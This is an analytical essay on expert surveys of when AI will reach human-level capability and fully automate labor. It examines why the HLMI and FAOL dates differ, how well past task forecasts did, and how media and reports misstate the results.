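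The time between the surveys could explain all, some or none of the remaining difference. The contestants answered a little over a year after the ESPAI researchers. ESPAI's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year earlier over the previous six years. New models such as o3 could well have caused another large shift. However, the LEAP experts answered more than a year after the contestants and still gave 2050.

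The contest's definition should also make its date earlier, since contestants could ignore physical work and cost. LEAP's results suggest that this effect is modest. LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work, and it requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, where the contest required every cognitive task. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect LEAP's AGI no later than the contest's HLMI, apart from some delay before a company sells the system and most of the panel agrees that it qualifies. The exception would be someone who took the contest's "better than humans" to mean better than average people, which is easier than LEAP's standard of beating a professional at the 90th percentile. A few years of delay or a somewhat higher human standard could hardly account for the difference between 2030 and 2050.

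Differences between the respondents probably account for the largest share of the gap. The contestants had chosen to spend time predicting AI progress, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to find that worthwhile. Müller and Bostrom's AGI attendees gave a date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors, and Walsh's readers gave one 22 years earlier than the AI authors, though the wording was identical within each survey. A difference of that size could explain the remaining 13 years even if the definition and the passage of time had no effect.

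These estimates can't be added up into shares, because the time between surveys and the difference in respondents could each explain all of the remaining gap. The LEAP comparison is more informative than the others only because LEAP was a later survey and asked about an apparently easier event. Both would be expected to produce an earlier forecast, but LEAP's forecast was later, which makes a difference in respondents much more likely. If the easier event had received the earlier date, as in most such comparisons, the effects of the definition and the respondents would have been impossible to separate.

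The Forecasting Research Institute could measure the effect of the definition by randomly giving half of its panel the contest's wording and the other half its own. AI Impacts already assigns its two questions at random, so the gap between its HLMI and FAOL forecasts is much better evidence about wording than the 17-year gap between the ESPAI and contest forecasts.

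## Deciding whether the disagreement is about definitions or facts

A researcher who forecasts HLMI for 2047 and a colleague who forecasts FAOL for 2116 may not disagree. They answered different questions, and each might have accepted the other's date. The meaning of the gap depends on what respondents had in mind when they answered.

### Three readings of the gap

If the disagreement is about definitions, respondents pictured different events for the two questions. Someone who took HLMI to mean software, and FAOL to mean software plus robots, could sensibly forecast different dates for them. The gap would disappear once everyone had the same event in mind, and a user of the survey would only need to choose the date for the event they care about.

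On the unformed-beliefs reading, respondents pictured much the same event but had no settled forecast of when it would happen, so they worked out a date when AI Impacts asked for one. The wording and earlier questions affected what came to mind. The gap between the two dates would then be a framing effect, and neither date would deserve much trust.

If the disagreement is about facts, respondents understood both questions and expect decades to pass between machines that can do all tasks and machines that can do all occupations. Someone using the forecasts could then accept both dates as stated, and the long interval between them would also be a forecast worth reporting.

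The definitional and empirical readings overlap, because someone who pictures robots only when asked about FAOL also has a belief about how slowly robotics will advance. Asking one person to consider both questions together would show the difference. If the empirical reading is right, they would keep both dates and could name work that people would still do better in 2080. If the definitional reading is right, they would realize they had misunderstood one of the questions and change a date.

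Published accounts sometimes conflate these readings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the FAOL result as a settled example of a framing effect. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues leave open whether it is one. They direct readers to a section called "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL," but the section has the more neutral title "Differences between HLMI and FAOL." They probably changed the heading and missed the cross-reference.

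### What random assignment establishes

Groups often disagree because they have seen different evidence. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff were also more likely to say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (59%, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work). The disagreement might shrink if each group knew what the other had seen.

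The gap in ESPAI can't come from differences between the two groups of respondents, because AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random. If the HLMI group had been asked the FAOL question instead, its dates would have been close to those the FAOL group gave.

Random assignment also makes it possible to calculate a minimum for how many people the choice of question affected. Let H be the number of years a researcher would give for an even chance of HLMI, and F the number the same researcher would give for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of HLMI answers were 50 years or less, and at least half of FAOL answers were 70 years or more. Even if these two sets of people overlapped as little as possible,

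P(H ≤ 50 and F ≥ 70) ≥ 0.85 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.35

At least about 35% of researchers would have given a date 20 or more years later if asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) rather than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The true share could be much higher, but the survey can't measure it because each person dated only one milestone.

Random assignment can't show which of the three readings is right, since all of them predict that similar groups would give different dates. No one in the survey was disputing a definition, either. AI Impacts asked every respondent about the long-run impact of HLMI, so the people who dated FAOL also encountered the idea of HLMI, but they weren't asked to date it or to compare the two milestones.

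The closest thing to a comparison is a question about how likely machines are to be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer in 2023 was 60%. Only about 280 people answered, but Grace and colleagues report a similar median of 50% in 2016. These answers are the survey's best evidence against the empirical reading, though they could be as unsettled as the forecast dates.

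### The spread of answers within one question

Researchers' answers to the same question differed more than the median answers to the two questions. In the fixed-probabilities answers that Adamczewski lists, the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) varied sevenfold across the middle 70% of respondents. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it varied tenfold. The two medians differ by a factor of 3.5. At least 15% of FAOL respondents gave a date no later than the median HLMI answer.

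Because of the random assignment, this spread can't explain the gap, and it needs its own explanation.

Some of the disagreement is probably empirical, since researchers can look at the same systems and make different guesses about how far current methods will go. Experience doesn't seem to move them toward a particular date. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts, although each comparison included only a little over 200 people. Forecasts did differ by the region where respondents took their first degree, but that might partly reflect how people from different countries understood the English wording.

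People who read the same question may picture different events. One HLMI respondent may include plumbing while another thinks only of desk work, and their dates would differ even if they agreed about how every kind of machine will develop. Comparing how unsure individuals were with how much they disagreed with each other suggests that such differences in interpretation may have been more common with FAOL.

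| | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
| FAOL | 40 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

For HLMI, the range between the median 10% and 90% answers covers the whole spread in the last column. Someone who gave those median answers would consider most colleagues' dates quite possible. For FAOL, the range is much narrower than the spread, so respondents seem to have been surer of their own dates than their disagreement justified. That could happen if they had different events in mind and each was fairly confident about their own. Overconfidence about a single event would produce the same pattern. The comparison is also rough because the medians come from separate answers, and it's possible that no respondent gave all of them.

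Adamczewski found two clusters in FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and one near 100%. These too might come from two interpretations of the question or from two schools of thought about the same event. The fitted curves may also exaggerate the division.

### Whether researchers notice that they disagree

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much," 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot." In 2016, more than half had said "not much," and AI Impacts concluded that researchers didn't seem aware of how much their predictions varied.

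The answers support that conclusion only weakly. The question didn't define "not much," and many people must be near the middle of any set of forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 30% of respondents gave dates at least 13 years before or 30 years after the median, so it is a little surprising that only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. But someone who is very unsure of their own date could reasonably consider a 15-year difference minor.

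A better test would use the anonymized answers to check whether people who said "not much" gave HLMI dates closer to the median than people who said "a lot." If both groups were equally far from the median, respondents would seem to have little idea where their colleagues stand.

We can learn little about the gap from this question because it covered only HLMI. But if many researchers have never compared forecasts with colleagues in detail, they have had few chances to discover that they mean different things by "every task."

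### Dropping the contested words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is for the parties to stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a sentence that they still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was at least partly about facts. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

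The philosopher William James gave a well-known example. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? People who give opposite answers can agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so they would have nothing left to argue about if they stopped using the phrase "go round."

Chalmers designed the test for people who disagree, and ESPAI's two random groups presumably don't, so the test needs some adapting. If AI Impacts asked both groups when machines could run a hospital ward overnight, they should give about the same date whichever reading is right. A useful test would replace each milestone with a concrete description and check whether the dates still differ. One group could see a list of everything the night staff do, including deciding which patient has to wait, and say when machines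 could do every item better and more cheaply. The other could say when machines could run the whole ward better and more cheaply. If the gap nearly disappeared, the words "task" and "occupation" probably caused most of it. If the date for the whole ward were still decades later, respondents would seem to expect a real delay between machines doing all the parts of a job and machines doing the job.

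The existing data allow a related check, because some people in both groups also dated narrow tasks such as folding laundry. Each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates and each person dated four, so roughly 2,400 people dated tasks. About 2,000 of the 2,778 respondents did not date FAOL, so at least roughly 400 people must have dated both FAOL and some tasks. An analyst could compare the FAOL group's task dates with the HLMI group's. If the FAOL group also gave later dates for folding laundry, and the tasks came after the milestone questions as they did in 2022, then thinking about surgeons and scientists had probably made them more cautious about AI in general. That would support the unformed-beliefs reading. If the two groups' task dates matched, the cause of the gap would be specific to how people answered the milestone questions.

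Chalmers accepts that people can run out of simpler words for stating a real disagreement, so the test isn't conclusive. This is less of a problem for forecasts about work than for disputes in philosophy, because forecasters have plenty of concrete jobs to describe.

### Answers made up on the spot

Chalmers's test works best when people already have a belief they can restate in other words. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that many Americans had such beliefs about public policy. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had guessed.

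Converse studied answers to a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on this question, while the rest answered more or less at random.

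People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of respondents offered a view on a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". The high response rates to individual ESPAI questions therefore don't prove that respondents had already formed forecasts.

Later researchers explained unstable answers differently. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability came from vague questions, which measured fairly stable opinions badly. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold many partly conflicting ideas about an issue and base their answers on whichever ones come to mind.

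For ESPAI, Achen's argument points toward the definitional reading, since vague words let people with settled forecasts answer about different events. Zaller and Feldman's theory supports a version of the unformed-beliefs reading that is more plausible than random guessing, in which a forecast can draw on years of expertise and still change after a mention of surgeons. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed. The introduction in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* told respondents that the survey would take about 12 minutes and asked them to "just give us your current best guesses."

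Some mistakes in the 2023 answers also fit Achen's explanation. Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 of 2,752 people because they gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date, which is impossible. Answers from 67 people had probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the respondent had divided one total among three dates. These people may have had good forecasts and misunderstood how to enter them. The exclusions keep such answers out of the published dates, but there is no similar way to detect people who misunderstood what "task" meant.

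Random guessing alone can't produce the gap, because two large random groups would give similar results. So even if experts' beliefs are unformed, something in the questions must move their FAOL guesses later. Individual answers can be unstable while the median of hundreds of them barely changes, so finding the gap in three surveys doesn't show that beliefs are settled. The clearest sign that they are unsettled is that changing only the answer format doubled the forecast wait for HLMI.

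Asking the same people again after a few weeks would show how firm their forecasts are. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 ESPAI respondents across two surveys, but those respondents answered three years apart, which is long enough for well-informed people to change their minds for good reasons.

An analyst could also check whether the gap is smaller among people who had thought more about HLMI timing. If 7.6% of FAOL respondents had thought about it a great deal, that would be only about 59 people, split between two answer formats, so the analysis would also need to include people who had thought about it "a lot". A smaller gap in this combined group would be evidence against the empirical reading, but it might not distinguish between the other two readings, because people who have thought about the subject may also read definitions more carefully.

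### Questioning two experts

Suppose a government official asks two experts when machines will outperform people at all work. Rao says 2040 and Lind says 2110. The official questions them further before deciding whether to report a 70-year disagreement.

The official asks each expert how likely they think machines are to reach human level by the date they gave. Rao meant an even chance. Lind meant near certainty and puts the even chance at 2100, so their even-chance dates are 60 years apart.

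The next question is whether employers must be using the machines. Rao had assumed that the machines only needed to be able to do the work, while Lind had assumed that they would have replaced every human employee. Under Rao's definition, Lind forecasts 2075, which leaves their forecasts 35 years apart.

The official then asks them to stop using the words "tasks," "jobs" and "automation," and to say when machines could run a hospital ward overnight better and more cheaply than people. Rao had been thinking of separate tasks, such as reading scans, and says a whole ward would take until 2052. Lind had been thinking of whole jobs and stays with 2075.

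The experts' dates are still 23 years apart, but both dates now refer to the same event at the same probability, so further definitions won't help. When the official asks for reasons, Rao says that AI will greatly speed up research on robots. Lind expects machines to need many years of supervised practice with patients before they can outperform nurses. These are claims about the world, and the experts can agree on what evidence would bear on them, such as how quickly care robots improve in their first hospital trials.

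A month later, the official asks each expert for a probability instead of a year. Lind again gives a 50% chance by 2075. Rao gives only a 30% chance by 2052, after earlier naming that as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Rao's forecast is less settled than it seemed, so the 23-year gap between their dates is a rough measure of how much they disagree.

In Chalmers's terms, the dispute was partly verbal. Different understandings of the question accounted for 47 of the 70 years between the two forecasts, mostly because of one misunderstanding about adoption. Another pair of experts might have agreed on a date, or changed their dates at every question without being able to say why. AI Impacts can't question thousands of people this way, but interviewing a few dozen respondents soon after the survey would show how often each kind of difference occurs.

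### Which readings the evidence supports

The empirical reading has the least support, because respondents' answers about machines after HLMI conflict with it. Most of the gap probably comes from different ideas of the event, and unsettled beliefs probably made people easier to influence through the wording and the earlier questions. No one has measured how much each contributes.

| Observation | Readings it supports |
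|---|---|
| Random groups gave 50% dates 69 years apart | All three |
| FAOL came later in 2016, 2022 and 2023 | All three |
| Median 60% chance that machines are vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI | Definitional or unformed beliefs |
| Surgeons and AI researchers came later than HLMI | Mainly definitional, possibly unformed beliefs |
| FAOL respondents seemed sure of their dates but disagreed widely | Definitional, weakly |
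| Answer format doubled the wait for HLMI | Unformed beliefs |
| Only 7.6% had thought a great deal about HLMI timing | Unformed beliefs, weakly |
| 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher | None in particular |

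## Checking the forecasts against what has happened

Neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived, and their 50% dates are decades away, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. But ESPAI respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and AI systems have since done enough of them to give some idea of how well researchers judge progress in their own field.

### The 2016 task forecasts

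Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. In ESPAI, a task counts as feasible if a lab could do it within a year. Levermore therefore took the median forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, a year after that point. By Levermore's count, AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts had implied about nine.

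| Median forecast for early 2022 | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore summarized the results as a Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the tasks, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. Multiplying their predicted waits by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29, so as of early 2023 their dates were not clearly too early or too late overall.

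The researchers' score of 0.21 is respectable but not impressive. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share AI had done, would have given the same score, although nobody could have known that share in advance. About 70% of the researchers' total error comes from six tasks that AI did years before their 50% dates, including writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Levermore's method exaggerates this error because it rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question. For example, a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten counts as 10% until the tenth year.

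Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, researchers had forecast a 50% chance that robots could fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee by early 2022, but a year later no lab had publicly shown a robot that could.

The scoring doesn't show which answer format did better, because Levermore left out the fixed-years answers, which started at ten years after the survey. That point passed in 2026, so an analyst could now compare the two formats on tasks such as writing a top-40 song, which had a median chance after ten years of 50% in one format and 27.5% in the other. This would be some of the first evidence on which format's HLMI date deserves more weight.

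### The unsolved mathematics problem

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2050, the latest such date for any of the survey's 39 narrow tasks. In the wording that Grace and colleagues print, AI receives a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems," and must "solve one without more input from humans." The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize.

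One of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks, none of which found an error.

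The problem was long-standing, but this proof, the best-known result of 2026, probably fails the condition about human input, so it is a poor example to cite against the survey. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report of months of repeated, expert-guided work.

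The Navier–Stokes problem is a better example. The question is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that they can, with a version in Lean. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and they had a solution after about 88 hours. That set of problems is very close to the survey's idea of a list.

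It is still unclear what OpenAI told the agents at the start. The company began its effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the problems. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has alleged that OpenAI had learned of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, which two other mathematicians had originally developed. Using published ideas doesn't breach the survey's condition, since human mathematicians do the same, but giving the agents a hint about which idea to try might.

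A larger release in October 2026 removes most of this doubt. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints, but the survey's task requires only one solution.

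AI therefore met the conditions by October 2026, 24 years before the forecast date. Researchers had not become more optimistic in the meantime. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a median date of about 2054 from the 2024 ESPAI. That survey took place less than two years before AI solved the problem.

A single early success doesn't prove that the forecast was badly calibrated, because a 50% chance of success by 2050 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. The forecast should be scored on the chance researchers gave of success on the mathematics problem by 2026, which an analyst could calculate from the anonymized answers.

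### Theorems and research papers

In 2023, researchers expected AI to be capable of a related task in 2045, 22 years later. The task was to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals, "routinely and autonomously," and also to come up with those theorems in the first place. In 2016, the median researcher had expected this to take 50 years.

OpenAI's October results go a long way toward meeting the first half. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so producing more of them takes little computing. The model didn't come up with the problems, though.

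There is less evidence for the second half. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic described how Claude unintentionally produced a different theorem when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the result raised the best known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. One unplanned discovery isn't routine, so the task seems nearly but not fully met.

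Researchers forecast that AI would manage a third task, producing a conference-quality machine learning paper from a one-sentence question, in 2042. This forecast is harder to judge. The closest measurement is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that AI had scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, where 1 is the level of human experts. But every RE-Bench problem comes with working starter code and a numerical measure of success. The survey's task has neither, so the score doesn't show whether AI can do it. Researchers also forecast that AI would be able to wire a new house in 2040, and results in mathematics and coding are even weaker evidence about that.

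### How other forecasters did

Epoch AI also reviewed predictions that 421 people made about 2025 in the contest whose entrants gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
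| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The entrants forecast most benchmark scores well but revenue badly. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so a good one-year record doesn't show whose long-range date to trust. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much they matter.

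Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project describe this contest's definition of HLMI differently. Epoch AI gives it in ESPAI's words, "seemingly including robotics," whereas the AI Futures Project says it covers only cognitive tasks. If Epoch AI is right, the definition can't explain any of the gap between 2030 in this contest and 2047 in ESPAI, so differences in timing and respondents would have to explain even more of it.

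The experts on the LEAP panel were much too cautious about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their late-2025 forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than forecast. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the experts' 2026 forecast implied.

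Todd compared several groups in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The comparison was informal, and different questions might change the ranking. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but also mostly underestimated progress, for example by giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by December 2027.

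Here too, short-run accuracy is a poor guide to long-run dates. On the LEAP panel, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts did.

### What follows for HLMI and FAOL

The forecasting errors in mathematics are a reason to doubt late dates. Researchers' date for HLMI falls between their dates for the two mathematical tasks, and AI has already done one of those tasks and come close to doing the other. When asked which occupations would be automated last, researchers often named jobs in computing or mathematics, and whatever led them to misjudge the mathematical tasks may also have distorted those answers.

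Early success on some tasks need not move the two dates, because each depends on the last and hardest item. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master mathematics in 2050, surgery in 2060 and running a hospital ward in 2080. The forecaster's date for machines doing everything is then 2080. If machines master mathematics early, that date stays the same unless the success also changes the forecaster's mind about hospital wards, perhaps because AI that can do research will speed up work on robots.

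The tasks that can be scored so far are also a biased sample. A forecast of 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if the task has already been done, which means the forecast was too late. Forecasts with nearer dates can be wrong in either direction, and in the 2016 survey those for robots and games tended to be too early. If physical jobs are the last to be automated, researchers could have forecast mathematics too late and still have forecast HLMI too early.

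None of this favors one wording over the other. If researchers generally underestimate AI, both dates will be too late. Waiting a few more years won't help much either. In Adamczewski's averages, the chance of human-level AI within ten years was 18.3% when the question asked about HLMI and 6.0% when it asked about FAOL. If both questions describe the same event and it hasn't happened by 2033, the FAOL answers will have given that outcome a 94.0% chance and the HLMI answers 81.7%, a ratio of only 1.15. If it has happened, the HLMI answers will look better by about three to one. The forecasts for retail salespeople and truck drivers can be checked sooner.

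Success on tasks may also be weak evidence about whole occupations. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench has tidy problems and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, though that is better evidence about adoption than about what machines could do.

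The Riemann proof shows how much of a job can remain after machines help with its hardest task. Alpöge chose where to search. The proof came without a readable explanation, and Rubinstein has been using AI models to draft one. The second version was 265 pages long, with much still to write up. Choosing problems and explaining results are both part of a mathematician's job, and someone who reads "every task" narrowly could expect people to keep doing them for many years after machines can prove theorems. But most of OpenAI's October results apparently needed no guidance after the first prompt, so people's share of the work could also shrink quickly.

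## Reporting the forecasts accurately

The accuracy record so far gives no reason to prefer either wording of the question. A writer who reports only one date, nearly always 2047, is therefore making a choice that readers can't see.

### How the later date gets lost

On August 4, 2022, Grace announced that year's survey results in a blog post that put an even chance of HLMI 37 years away, in 2059, and gave no date for FAOL. Grace acknowledged in a parenthesis that the forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers, although that question had produced strikingly later dates in 2016. Grace also noted that the team had not yet checked for "the bigger framing effect," presumably the gap between the two questions. People who repeat a forecast seldom include such caveats. The FAOL date was later reported as 2164, more than a century after the HLMI date. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts'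 FAQ that misunderstandings about the survey's methods had spread, perhaps partly because the post was so terse.

AI Impacts was more careful when it summarized the next survey, from 2023, telling readers near the start that the two questions had received very different answers and that individuals disagreed a lot. But it also wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped "1-5 decades." That range combines a 13-year drop in one forecast with a 48-year drop in another, and a reader could easily mistake it for the margin of error on a single forecast.

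Of the academic citing works that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date. The sample is small, but if each choice had been a coin toss, the chance of all six giving only the HLMI date would have been 1 in 64. Two of the six are about the economics of transformative AI, where a forecast about occupations should be at least as relevant as one about tasks.

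News articles often give both dates but misstate what the second one means. In October 2025, PYMNTS put only 2047 in its headline and mentioned 2116 further down. It attributed the later date to a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation," but the FAOL question is also about feasibility. PYMNTS wrote in a subheading that human-level AI may arrive "decades earlier than expected," although the date in the headline had moved by 13 years. It also didn't mention that the researchers had answered the survey two years earlier.

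VentureBeat did better, reporting both 50% dates, both definitions and the condition that science continues undisrupted. But its opening paragraphs give the 10% and 50% dates for HLMI and only the 10% date for FAOL, so anyone who stops there will think the milestones are ten years apart. VentureBeat also wrote that FAOL would occur when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable, which would be true as soon as machines could do one job. The survey's definition requires all occupations to be fully automatable.

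A more serious mistake is to report a probability as a share of people. Describing the AI Impacts survey, Field wrote that the median expert answered 2061 and that "10% answered 2026." But the pooled forecast would reach 10% in 2026 if every researcher gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by then, even though none of them would expect it by that year. The 2061 date was also outdated. It matches the pooled forecast from 2016, but Field described a survey of "thousands of authors," which fits only the 2023 survey, whose date was 2047.

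RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives both dates, 2047 and 2116, in its summary, but its methods chapter lists only 2047 under the key findings from expert surveys. The 69-year difference appears two paragraphs later, among the limitations, without the date 2116. The report says that every coauthor independently reviewed every reference in a final check, but it still wrongly claims that FAOL requires economic deployment and takes its definition of HLMI from a different survey. Catching a wrong definition requires comparing the report's wording with the questionnaire, because a reference check may confirm only that the cited paper exists and contains the number 2047.

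### The International AI Safety Report

Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, and many governments rely on it. The first edition (2025) says that some experts think risks such as large-scale unemployment are decades away, while others think AI could severely endanger public safety within a few years. These experts disagree with each other about risks, not about the date when machines will outperform human workers. ESPAI's two dates would be poor evidence of that disagreement, because AI Impacts got them by asking similar people different questions.

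*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) bases part of its discussion of AI in 2030 on scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the fastest scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks but mostly lag behind them at physical ones. This description is more useful than a label such as "AGI" because readers can tell whether it includes robots. The report also states that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have specific capabilities.

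A scenario describes what could happen but not how likely it is, so an official might want to add a probability from a survey. Neither ESPAI date would fit a scenario in which machines lag behind people at physical tasks, because both ESPAI questions include physical work unless respondents chose to ignore it.

### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result in the first report from its LEAP panel, and it corrected the wording within weeks. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress." For the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks, the experts' average answer was 23%. The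 institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the institute had dropped the words "best matching." A panelist could choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three even if much of it had not happened. One of the report's authors agreed to restore the phrase but defended calling the result a probability.

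On November 20 the critic added a second objection, that the panelists had forecast a share of votes rather than a probability. The table shows why the difference matters, using two invented forecasters who would both answer 23% if they gave the average share they expect.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the panel in 2030 | 23% will certainly choose "rapid" | A 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid," and a 77% chance that no one does |
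| Average expected share | 23% | 23% |
| Most likely share | 23% | 0% |
| Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" | 0% | 23% |

If V is the share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario, then

average expected value of V = chance that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid"

This average share equals the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" only if all its members are certain to agree, as Forecaster B believes they are. Panelists who disagree about the present state of AI are unlikely to be unanimous about it in 2030. Someone who thought like Forecaster B might also have answered 0%, by reporting the most likely share instead of the average.

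By December 2 the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is clumsier than the original but describes what the panelists forecast. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

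The critic also argued that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and panelists who expected less had no lower option. The institute's author did not concede this, and replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. A report on a multiple-choice forecast should describe all the options, because readers can't judge such a dispute without seeing them.

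In the discussion under the post, the same critic then overstated ESPAI's result, writing that AI Impacts had found a 69-year difference "essentially just by changing the word 'tasks' to 'occupations'." The two groups had also seen different earlier questions and instructions, which could have contributed to the difference.

### What pollsters must disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires its members to disclose the exact wording of any question whose results they report, along with any earlier instructions, questions, or other material that could reasonably be expected to influence the answers. They must also disclose who ran and paid for the survey, whom they tried to reach, how they selected people, how many answered and when, and how they processed the data.

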